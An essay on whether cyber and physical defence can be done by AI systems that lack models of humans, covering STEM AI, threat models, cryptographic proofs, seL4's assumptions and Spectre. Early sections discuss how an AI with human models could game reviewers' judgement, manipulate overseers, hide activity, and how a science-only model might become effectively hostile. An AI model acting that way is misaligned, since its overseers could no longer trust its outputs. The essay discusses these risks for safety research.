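# Can cyber and physical defence work be done without modelling adversaries?

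## What would it mean to defend something without modelling the attacker?

Security engineering is the design of systems that keep working when somebody tries to make them fail. It covers computers, networks, buildings, power grids and protection against diseases that someone might spread on purpose. Ordinary safety engineering deals with storms, worn parts and honest mistakes, but security engineers also face an opponent who looks for the weak point and chooses when to attack. Most of them therefore form some picture of the attacker's tools, goals and likely next move.

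Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed a powerful AI that contains no models of humans, other AI systems or itself. Such an AI, here called a restricted system, would work on science, engineering and mathematics. A human model is any representation of how people think, choose, approve or err that a system can use for prediction. The researchers hope that an AI without human models would be much worse at deceiving the people in charge of it.

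Defence is a hard test for this proposal. Much defensive work is engineering, which is what a restricted system is for, but defence is also the branch of engineering where the opponent's mind seems to matter most. If a restricted system turns out to be useless for defence, its owners must either protect themselves without it or build another AI with the knowledge they wanted to avoid.

### The case against human models

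In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked readers to imagine a very capable AI that designs a new city's mass transit system. Engineers first run it in isolation on made-up city data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. How much should that reassure anyone?

For Kumar and Garrabrant, how far a good-looking design can be trusted depends on whether the AI that produced it has human models. Without them, looking good is decent evidence that the design is good, because the AI had no way to aim for that appearance. An AI with an accurate model of what people approve of may have found a design that suits its reviewers. If that design doesn't move people around the city well, the reviewers will miss the problem, because the AI has modelled the judgement they use to check it and their audit is no longer independent. Kumar and Garrabrant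 compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, so that the higher the score climbs, the less it reveals about the student's grasp of the subject. They admit that some of the problem remains even without human models, because engineers who throw out odd-looking designs and debug the system are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But that selection happens only once per round of debugging, while an AI with human models can apply the same pressure at every step of its search.

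Their other main argument is that a bug can do worse damage in a system full of information about human preferences than in one that contains only information about puzzles. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and because raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else. The bug could not have had this effect without information about the raters' preferences.

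Manipulation comes under the same heading. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that breaking into supposedly secure systems, hiding activity from overseers and manipulating them all become easier with a good psychological model, which helps to predict the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will overlook. This is already an argument about security, with the AI as the possible attacker and human models as its knowledge of the defenders. (They have two further worries: that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling goal-directed people might produce goal-directed parts inside the AI. They think human models make the goal-directed parts only slightly more likely.)

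Kumar and Garrabrant also describe difficulties with building systems without human models. It isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Even if it can prove theorems or design atomically precise factories, somebody still has to use those results to make the future better. Written task descriptions tend to leave out things that people care about, and nobody knows how to automatically turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it. Even an abstract task contains some information about the people who set it. Human-like reasoning may also perform best on many jobs. For defence, the specification problem looks the most pressing, since "keep this safe" is a very vague request. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case for avoiding human models as decisive, but they think a developer should decide early whether to use them, because human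 modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all.

### STEM AI and its critics

Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training method called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, methods for reading what a neural network computes internally, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside those problems.

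Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best solver of STEM problems would probably be hostile in effect, because some intermediate goals help with almost any objective and can set a system against people. The recipe's protection therefore comes from the model's lack of complex models of human behaviour, not from good intentions. This lack would make the model far less able to trick people, and might also make it easier to stop goal-directed behaviour from forming at all. Hubinger notes that a model that considers only its own sandbox could still build another model that looks beyond it, so the recipe needs a further condition. Either the trained model must contain no internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or any such process must evaluate its outputs by a fixed standard and ignore their later consequences.

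How useful STEM AI would be remains an open question, which Hubinger calls perhaps one of the biggest sticking points. He also gives reasons for optimism. Protein folding and nanotechnology are pure STEM problems, and solving them could cure major illnesses and bring economic gains that "could easily surpass" those from any other advanced AI. But STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help to make later AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about humans and AIs together. It might also leave the world more exposed, by producing technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build. That worry is a reason to want a restricted system to help with defence, because people who use it to speed up technology will need protection from what others do with the results.

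An older proposal, *Behaviorist genie*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, has a wider ban. It would bar an AI from modelling any mind, including other AIs and to some degree itself, in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The AI would still be extremely good with material objects and technology. In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much effectiveness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a system would have something deeply wrong with it, and that the fault would probably show up in some other way.

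Developers have since moved both towards and away from the idea. The best-known models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is close to the worst starting point for a restricted system. One exception is Polymathic AI, a team that builds large models for scientific problems from astrophysics to molecular biology, described in Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026). Its project lead, Shirley Ho, was motivated by the complaint that chatbots have no grounding in physical reality, not by safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on an AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence as an active area of safety research, and cites the protein-folding system AlphaFold as highly able in one domain and easy to control. It also cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about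 biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model became over ten times more resistant to learning that knowledge in later training than models that had only received safeguards after their initial training. Nobody yet knows for which kinds of ability such filtering works. Filtering out people would mean removing far more text than filtering out pathogens, because most writing mentions people.

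The objection that bears most on defence came from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in 2021. Overseers can reward an AI for its results or for the way it reached them. Results can be fairly independent of people, as when a predicted protein structure is checked against the measured one. But feedback on reasoning comes from human judgement about what good reasoning looks like, and a system that learns from it will pick up information about the humans who give it. Garrabrant raised this point himself and Shah accepted it, but they drew opposite lessons. Shah argued that a developer who insists on no human models gives up human oversight of the system's reasoning, which could do a lot for safety, and that the reasoning may then take any form. He put the chances of the oversight route at more than a hundred times those of the route without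 human models. He also thought a STEM-only system might be the lower risk while it was somewhat smarter than people, but far more frightening beyond that, when it could learn about humans quickly if it had a reason to.

Garrabrant answered that the two routes carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should keep both open. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people had also changed. An overseer might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but telling whether it models people honestly or in order to manipulate them looked hopeless. I find it hard to say that either of them won the argument, and for defence the answer may well depend on the job, since a test rig can check whether a door holds but not whether a burglar would fall for a decoy.

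### Threat models, and four grades of knowledge

A threat model is a standard way for security engineers to describe an attacker. It states what they are protecting, against whom, and what they assume the attacker can do.

A small company that keeps its servers in a locked room might want to protect the machines and their data from a visitor who has no key, carries hand tools in a bag and can count on ten minutes alone in the corridor. Under that threat model, a door that withstands hand tools for twenty minutes is good enough. The same door wouldn't stop a cleaner with a master key, but the locksmith wouldn't be at fault, because the threat model left cleaners out.

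Practitioners disagree about how much of the attacker belongs in such a document. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the activity as risk assessment that models aspects of both the attack side and the defence side. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, starts from the system being built and what can go wrong with it, and warns against focusing too much on adversaries. One of the fifteen, Adam Shostack, had gone further in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on the blog Shostack + Friends. He argued that if American intelligence analysts with budgets in the billions could misjudge how divided Libya's tribes were, a programmer has little chance of thinking like a foreign military hacking unit. He also recalled a Microsoft developer who replied that he had no idea how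 attackers thought and no time to read a book about it. On this view, defenders can start from what they are building, though they still need to pay attention to what real attackers do.

That last qualification matters because knowing what attackers do is different from knowing how they think. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) describes adversaries by their capabilities, intent and targeting. The scale below is partly based on that list but is not an industry standard. Each grade adds to the ones above it.

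| Grade | What the defender takes into account |
|---|---|
| No attacker | Random faults only |
| Capability knowledge | What an attacker can do: inputs, access, tools, computing power. Nothing about wants or thoughts |
| Goal knowledge | What an attacker wants and how the attacker ranks targets |
| Behavioural knowledge | How real attackers, human or AI, perceive, decide and make mistakes |

A server room needs a smoke detector, a backup power supply and a floor above the flood line even if its defenders never consider an attacker. NIST uses the example of a server to show that the cause may matter little to the outcome, because a hardware fault, a power failure or an administrator's mistake can take it offline just as a deliberate attack can. Some precautions therefore help against attackers nobody had considered.

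With capability knowledge, the company also knows that an attacker may have a bag of tools and ten minutes. It now asks whether the walls continue above the false ceiling, since a person can climb, and whether a cheap device can copy the key cards. It can aim for a worst-case guarantee, a claim that holds for every attacker within the stated capabilities, whatever that attacker wants. For example, "Nobody with hand tools gets through this door in under twenty minutes" applies equally to a thief, a spy and a bored teenager.

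Goal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what the intruder is after, starts to matter once money is short, because it shows the company where to spend first. The company has reason to bolt down the racks if the intruder wants hardware to resell, and to encrypt the disks if the intruder wants customer records. An intruder who wants the company offline may ignore the room and cut the cable in the car park. According to NIST, knowing intent and targeting helps an organisation narrow the set of events worth considering.

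With behavioural knowledge, the company would know whether a visible camera puts intruders off, whether they give up after one failed attempt, and whether they would waste their ten minutes on a decoy cabinet by the door. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their plans to get around a safeguard they have noticed, for instance by delaying the attack. The company can list the possible changes of plan using only capability knowledge, but it needs a model of the burglar to predict which one a particular burglar will choose. It also needs a model of the receptionist to predict whether they will hold the door for a stranger with a heavy box, even if it doesn't model the stranger.

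On this scale, capability knowledge by definition includes no human model, while behavioural knowledge of human attackers plainly is one. Goal knowledge could be either, because a ranking of targets that somebody types in is only a list of numbers, but a system that works out the ranking from burglars' past choices is modelling burglars.

Whether a piece of defensive work needs knowledge of attackers is a separate question from whether the AI doing the work must have that knowledge. Whoever chose hand tools and twenty minutes as the standard for the twenty-minute door had to know something about intruders, but an engineer, human or artificial, can design a door to that standard without thinking about them. A system that knows nothing about burglars can therefore design the door, although its security still depends on someone else having known about them.

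## Can cryptography replace the attacker with a class of algorithms?

Cryptographers treat attackers much as the locksmith treated the visitor in the corridor, except that they try to prove their worst-case guarantees mathematically.

The habit goes back to the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who listed six requirements for military field ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that it should do no harm if the enemy captures the whole system, because its safety depends on a key that the users can easily change. An army that follows this principle assumes that the enemy has the manual, so it doesn't have to estimate how many clerks the enemy has bribed, as it would if it relied on a secret method.

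### The chosen-plaintext game

A proof also needs a definition of a successful attack. "The enemy reads the message" is too narrow, since an enemy who learns only whether an order means attack or retreat has learned plenty. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that covers partial leaks as well, and cryptographers now usually present it as a game between two programs, a challenger and an adversary. In the chosen-plaintext version, the adversary can obtain encryptions of messages it picks:

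1. The challenger picks a random secret key and flips a coin to get a hidden bit, 0 or 1.
2. The adversary sends any messages it likes, and the challenger returns their encryptions.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, numbered 0 and 1.
4. The challenger encrypts the one whose number matches the hidden bit and sends back the result.
5. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, even of the same two messages.
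6. The adversary outputs a guess at the hidden bit.

The adversary's advantage is twice its probability of guessing correctly, minus one. It is 0 for a program that flips a coin and 1 for one that is always right. A cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this test, because the adversary can request an encryption of message 0 and compare it with the ciphertext it has to identify. Secure encryption must therefore include some randomness.

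The adversary can be any probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm, meaning a program that may make random choices and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A scheme is secure if every such program has a negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that eventually shrinks faster than the inverse of any power of the key length. The definition doesn't mention motives, and the game lets the adversary choose anything, so a security engineer doesn't have to predict what an attacker would choose.

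In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, so they had the island broadcast that its water plant had failed. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. The trick depended on guessing correctly how Japanese listeners would react. A cryptographer who designs against the chosen-plaintext game doesn't need to make such guesses, because they assume from the start that every trick of this kind will work.

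### A proof by reduction, with numbers

Almost no cipher in daily use has an unconditional proof of security. Cryptographers instead use reductions, which show how to turn any program that wins the game into one that solves a problem they believe is hard.

A simple encryption scheme can be built on AES, the standard cipher, which scrambles 128-bit blocks under a 128-bit key. To encrypt one block, the sender picks a random 128-bit number, scrambles it with AES, and combines the output with the message bit by bit using XOR. The sender transmits the random number and the result. A receiver with the key can recompute the AES output and XOR it with the result to recover the message.

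Suppose that some adversary wins the chosen-plaintext game against this scheme. A second program can use it to examine a sealed box that contains either AES with a secret key or a completely random function. The second program plays the challenger, flips the coin, and sends each random number through the box. If the adversary guesses the coin correctly, the program answers "AES", and otherwise "random". With a random function in the box, the adversary can do barely better than chance, because the output hides the message perfectly unless the same random number comes up twice. If the adversary does much better against AES, the second program can therefore tell AES from a random function.

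This argument bounds the adversary's advantage. Suppose the adversary obtains q = 2⁴⁰ encryptions, about a trillion, and can try t = 2⁸⁰ keys, which would take a machine that tests a billion keys a second about 38 million years. If nobody has a better attack on AES than guessing keys, the advantage is at most the sum of three terms.

| Where the advantage could come from | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
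| The challenge repeats an earlier random number | q / 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| AES never gives one output for two inputs, while a random function may | q² / 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁸ |
| The attacker hits on the right key | 2t / 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁷ |

The total is about one in 94 trillion, and it holds for anyone who stays within the stated number of encryptions and guesses. The bound also shows when to stop using a key. With an older cipher such as Triple DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the middle term reaches 1 after about four billion blocks, or 34 gigabytes, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

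The last row depends on an assumption about AES that nobody has proved. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, makes the same point about public-key schemes, where anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt. A reduction shows that an efficient attack would solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody knows for certain how hard that problem is. People gain confidence in such assumptions by trying to break them and failing. AI systems are also used to look for attacks. A cryptographer's post from July, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), describes how Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found an improved attack on a version of AES with some of its rounds of scrambling removed.

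### An attacker who owns the network

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao had described a different sort of attacker in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). A Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages. The attacker can also be a registered user with their own key. But the model assumes perfect encryption, so a ciphertext reveals nothing without the right key. Because the model leaves out probabilities and running times, a program can search through the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks the protocol's security.

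Gavin Lowe did this in 1996 with a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978, in which two people prove their identities by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Lowe had found an attack in which Alice starts an honest conversation with a dishonest user, Mallory. Mallory re-encrypts her opening message for Bob, passes Bob's reply back to Alice, and lets her decrypt the number that Bob wants to see. Bob then believes he is talking to Alice. The protocol was only a few lines long, yet the flaw had gone unnoticed for seventeen years. A general-purpose checking program could find it once Lowe had described the protocol and the attacker's powers. Adding Bob's name to his reply fixes the flaw.

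Dolev and Yao's attacker cannot exploit a weak cipher. The adversary in the chosen-plaintext game can, but it is confined to a single encryption scheme and may make only the requests the game allows.

### What may the attacker ask?

People still have to write that list of requests, and they can leave something out. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998), Daniel Bleichenbacher showed the harm such an omission could do to SSL, the protocol that then protected web shopping. A browser would choose a secret, pad it to full length in a fixed format, and encrypt it with the server's key for RSA, a public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Some servers sent back a distinctive error message when a decrypted block didn't begin with the bytes 0 and 2, as a correctly padded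 block does.

This error message was useful to an attacker because anyone can multiply an RSA-encrypted message by a number of their choice, without being able to read the original or the result, by multiplying the ciphertext by a suitable factor. Bleichenbacher's attacker records a ciphertext, sends the server many altered versions, and notes which ones it accepts. Each acceptance means the altered message falls within a known, narrow range, which rules out most candidates for the original. After roughly a million requests, only one candidate is left, and the attacker can read the recorded session.

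The attacker never factors the key. The chosen-plaintext game did not cover this attack because its adversary can request encryptions but learns nothing about decryptions. Chosen-ciphertext security covers it by also letting the adversary ask the challenger to decrypt any ciphertext except the challenge.

Theorists had already defined this stronger game. Moni Naor and Moti Yung published a version in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published the full one in 1991. Many engineers thought it excessive, since no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers. Bleichenbacher showed that a server could partly do so by accident, and within months the RSA standard recommended a padding method designed for the stronger game. Theorists had therefore defined a suitable attacker seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack, without observing anyone, but it took an attack on real software to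 show that the extra caution was justified. Even so, in 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that variants of the attack still worked against sites including Facebook and PayPal.

### A proof that survived its own refutation

The 2017 key reinstallation attack (KRACK) is stranger, because it defeated a protocol that had a security proof. When a phone joins a WPA2-protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

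Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2's four-way handshake in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) without learning the key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then confirms with a fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point sends the third again, because radio links are unreliable. Many devices responded by installing the same key again, which also reset the counter that keeps each packet's encryption different. An attacker positioned between the phone and the access point could cause resets at will by blocking the fourth message.

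After the reset, the phone encrypts new packets with the same scrambled output it used for old ones. An attacker who knows or guesses the contents of an old packet can work out that output and use it to read the new packet. Chance alone would produce this kind of repetition with probability 2⁻⁸⁸ (first row of the table above).

The theorem still holds under Vanhoef and Piessens's attack, because the key stays secret and both sides are who they claim to be. Changhua He and colleagues had modelled the exchange of messages but not the moment when a device starts to use the key, so their proof did not rule out installing it twice. Vanhoef later recalled that he got the idea while looking at the function that installs the key in the OpenBSD operating system and wondering what would happen if it ran a second time. The missing fact was about Wi-Fi equipment, not criminals. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin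 Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a new model that includes counters and key installation, and proved that the patched protocol resists this family of attacks.

### How much is such a proof worth?

Thirteen years before KRACK, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started an argument about the value of these theorems with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). Both were well-known cryptographers, and Koblitz was one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography. They thought the word "proof" led people to trust results that were often wrong, loose or irrelevant.

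One flawed proof concerned OAEP, the padding method that the RSA standard adopted after Bleichenbacher's attack. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP with a security proof in 1994, but in 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not establish full chosen-ciphertext security. Other researchers soon repaired the argument for RSA. A correct proof can still be too loose to guarantee much. Suppose that breaking a key takes 2⁸⁰ steps, but the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰ when it converts an attack on the scheme into an attack on the key. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, which one computer can complete in about twenty minutes. Designers often ignored this loss when they chose key sizes. Real attackers also don't keep to the model. Koblitz and Menezes preferred the term "reductionist" security, which implies less than "provable" security.

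The replies varied in tone. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer at all, and accused the pair of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical work. Ivan Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a proof means for a working system. Some of those criticised had been working on the looseness problem for years. In 1996, Bellare and Rogaway had pointed out that a popular type of RSA signature had a loose reduction, and designed a replacement with a tight one.

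KRACK seems to support Koblitz and Menezes's criticism of how people read security theorems, since a correct theorem failed to protect Wi-Fi users. But because the 2005 proof listed its assumptions, Vanhoef and Piessens could identify exactly which step it omitted, and Cremers and colleagues could add that step. A designer who was merely confident in the handshake would have left nothing so specific to correct. The theorists therefore have the better case on whether to keep proving such theorems.

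### When the class of algorithms changes

Even a complete list of the adversary's requests doesn't settle what the adversary can compute. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that in 1994, 17 years after RSA was introduced, Peter Shor discovered an efficient way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, though nobody had yet built one of any useful size. If the adversary may be a quantum algorithm, RSA is insecure, and so is elliptic-curve cryptography, which rests on a related problem.

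Some proofs also need new arguments, even where the underlying problem stays hard. A reduction may run the adversary, return it to a saved state and run it again with different inputs. This is easy when the adversary is an ordinary program, but in general a quantum adversary's state cannot be copied, and measuring it disturbs it.

Today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone to break either system, although Physics World reports new results suggesting that both may come under threat sooner than many scientists had predicted. Attackers can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so NIST has already chosen post-quantum replacements, which are designed to resist adversaries with quantum computers. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.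 Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure to run faster.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two families of structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people who use the standards to do nothing for now. The two verdicts are compatible because Aaronson was describing how the difficulty grows as the problem's degree becomes extremely large, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against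 the smallest standard versions. A polynomial-time adversary is convenient for proving theorems, but choosing a key size requires an estimate of how many operations an attack would take.

Two days later US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods immediately. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's list of algorithms to replace that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less confident, because the agency's older guidance had already left those curves out, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the new guidance does not call them broken or weakened. On 5 December Anthropic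 (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies have withheld the methods. Because the weaknesses had always existed, threat models that relied on that mathematics had for years underestimated what an attacker could compute.

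AI agents have also reduced the computation needed to attack old RSA keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two findings from November 2026, neither of which threatens keys of 2048 bits or more. The first reduces the work of forging a signature from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391, mostly through better code and organisation, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). The forger also needs a device that will sign about four billion blocks of the forger's choosing, so this attack also depends on what the attacker is allowed to request. The second would reduce the work of factoring each additional key about thirtyfold after a shared preparation, but nobody has yet implemented it.

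Defenders can prepare for such surprises without guessing who will exploit them. CIRG recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't defeat both. It also recommends building systems in which operators can quickly replace a single scheme. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to make such replacements in running systems.

This work suits a restricted system. Searching for a faster factoring algorithm or checking a reduction is mathematics, and a proof inside one of these models requires only knowledge of the attacker's capabilities. The models themselves are the weaker part. Bleichenbacher and Vanhoef attacked real protocols and showed that the models left out facts about error messages and repeated key installations. A restricted system with access to the code and the standards might also find such gaps, if someone has told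 it which outcomes count as a break.

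## What does a proof that software is secure leave open to an attacker?

A sound protocol gives little protection if the program that runs it copies the key into a log file. Formal verification extends mathematical proof from protocols to programs. An engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do, and a model of the machine, which describes in logic what each instruction does to memory. The proof shows that the program, running on the modelled machine, meets the specification for every possible input. A proof checker, usually a fairly small program, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The trusted base is everything assumed in the proof: the hardware, the model, the specification, the checker, and any code that the proof leaves out.

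The paper *seL4* uses a line of C code to show how proof differs from testing. The line divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. A tester who tries 4 and 2, then 8 and 16, runs every part of the line without a crash, but the program crashes on 0 and −1 because the larger number is 0. An attempt to prove that the line never crashes would fail on this case, because a proof has to cover every pair of numbers.

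The paper counts only the divisions by zero, but the line has another bug. Whole numbers in C usually run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If the smaller number is the lowest of these and the larger is −1, dividing them gives an answer one too big to fit, and an ordinary PC will typically abort the program. A proof catches this only if the model of the machine includes the limit. If the model allows whole numbers of any size, somebody could add a check for zero and prove that the line never crashes, even though it still can.

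### What the seL4 team proved

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel from the Australian research centre NICTA. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can undo every other protection. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible and runs everything else, including the drivers for disks and network cards, as ordinary programs. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code when the team published its first proof, while Linux has tens of millions of lines. Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities, tokens that each grant a certain kind of access to a certain object.

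*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a project that had by then produced 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The central proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code only ever does what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. This rules out many classic attacks. An attacker can't overflow one of the kernel's buffers, make the kernel run foreign code or freeze it with a strange request, because the specification allows none of these outcomes.

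A second proof covers integrity, which means that a program can change only what its capabilities permit. A third covers confidentiality. It applies to any two runs of the machine in which program A holds different secrets but the memory and registers that program B can read start with the same contents. If nobody has given A a way to send information to B, those contents will continue to match between the two runs, however long they last.

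Confidentiality needed a separate proof because functional correctness doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the specification lets the kernel label a new object with any unused number. A kernel that picks an even number when a secret bit is 0 and an odd number when it is 1 follows the specification, but leaks the bit to any program that creates an object. A further proof connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler on supported processors.

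These theorems hold for any program running above the kernel, whatever its purpose, so they cover both a word processor and malware that a government spent five years writing. They are worst-case guarantees against an attacker who can run any program on the machine.

But someone still has to assign the capabilities. If a car maker gives the entertainment system a capability to write to the brake controller, seL4 will allow the write, as specified. The paper *seL4* states that whether a system is secure depends on the application and the people who use it.

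### An attacker's guide to the assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page on the project's website, lists the assumptions one at a time. The list is about engineering and hardly mentions attackers. Each item nevertheless implies that there is something an attacker cannot do.

| What the proofs take for granted | What an attacker must therefore be unable to do |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code are correct | Find a bug in them |
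| The hardware works as modelled, within its operating conditions | Tamper with the chips, overheat them or flip bits in memory |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Profit from an out-of-date entry |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state | Interfere with the machine as it starts |
| The team found every condition for the kernel's own use of virtual memory to be safe | Find a condition the team missed |
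| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | Plug in such a device, or take one over |
| For confidentiality only: the model includes every channel that carries information | Learn anything from timing |

Some of these assumptions are modest. People can review a few hundred lines of assembly by hand, and the team has also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. The boot assumption matters more when an attacker has unsupervised physical access to the computer. If the attacker replaces the kernel on the disk before the machine starts, the theorems about seL4 remain true but don't apply to that machine, because it is no longer running seL4.

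Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. In 2004 the security researcher Maximillian Dornseif showed that an iPod running his software could read and overwrite the memory of a computer it was connected to by FireWire. Such a device could also overwrite a verified kernel such as seL4. Builders who want seL4's theorems to hold for their systems must therefore exclude DMA devices or verify their drivers too, because the drivers run outside the kernel and the original proof doesn't cover them.

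An attacker can break the hardware assumption without physical access to the machine. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could flip bits in many ordinary memory chips just by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of Linux. seL4's integrity theorem would offer no protection against this on a machine with vulnerable chips. The theorem covers every program an attacker could write, but it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

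The seL4 team states on the page that the last assumption in the table is false. The confidentiality proof covers the places where the kernel stores information but not how long operations take. The list of assumptions still helps reviewers a great deal, because they can examine a handful of specific claims and leave thousands of lines of C to the proof. Attackers can read the same list, and *seL4* advises anyone who wants to attack the proved properties to look there.

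### Spectre

Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory much faster than main memory. A program can often tell from how long it takes to access data whether something has used that data recently. Leaks through timing, power use or another effect that the formal model omits are called side channels. Researchers had known about cache timing for years, but most people treated it as a problem for cryptographic code.

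In January 2018 several groups of researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that worked on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. It exploits speculative execution. When a processor is waiting for the data that determines which branch of a program to run, it predicts the branch and starts running it. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and runs the correct branch.

Suppose a trusted program receives a number from outside, checks that it is within the length of a list, reads that entry of the list, and uses the entry to look something up in a second table. The attacker first sends many valid numbers, so that the processor will predict that the check succeeds. Then the attacker sends a number far past the end of the list, chosen so that the "entry" is a byte of somebody's password. While the length of the list is still arriving from slow memory, the processor predicts success,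 reads the secret byte, and fetches the matching part of the second table. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the part of the table it fetched stays in the cache. The attacker then times an access to the part of the table for each of the byte's 256 possible values, and the fastest access reveals the byte. In *Spectre Attacks*, Paul Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second this way on a laptop.

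The program's length check was correct. A programmer could have proved that the program never uses an entry past the end of the list, and the theorem would still be true of its results. But the processor read the entry anyway, then undid every effect that an ordinary model of the machine describes. Spectre therefore breaks confidentiality but not functional correctness or integrity, since the usual models omit cache timing and instructions that run and are then undone.

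Finding this problem does not seem to have required understanding attackers. Jann Horn, one of the discoverers, reportedly came across it while reading Intel's manuals to find out how the processor would handle some demanding code. The missing fact was about chips, just as the fact missing from the Wi-Fi proof was about radio equipment. Closing the gap also takes hardware knowledge. Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 project, reported in 2018 that an operating system could not close every timing channel on some processors then on sale. The following year, they and Tom Chothia published a design for seL4 that clears or divides up shared hardware when the kernel switches between programs. The design needs some help from the chip maker.

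Other researchers check timing separately from the proof or try to include it in the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The proofs cover what the code computes, so the developers had to add two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to check whether its running time depends on secrets, and turn their measurements into a pass or fail. Nasrabadi (2025) takes the second approach with CryptoBap, a framework that verifies the machine code of cryptographic protocols and also deals with leaks from a processor's inner workings.

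### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

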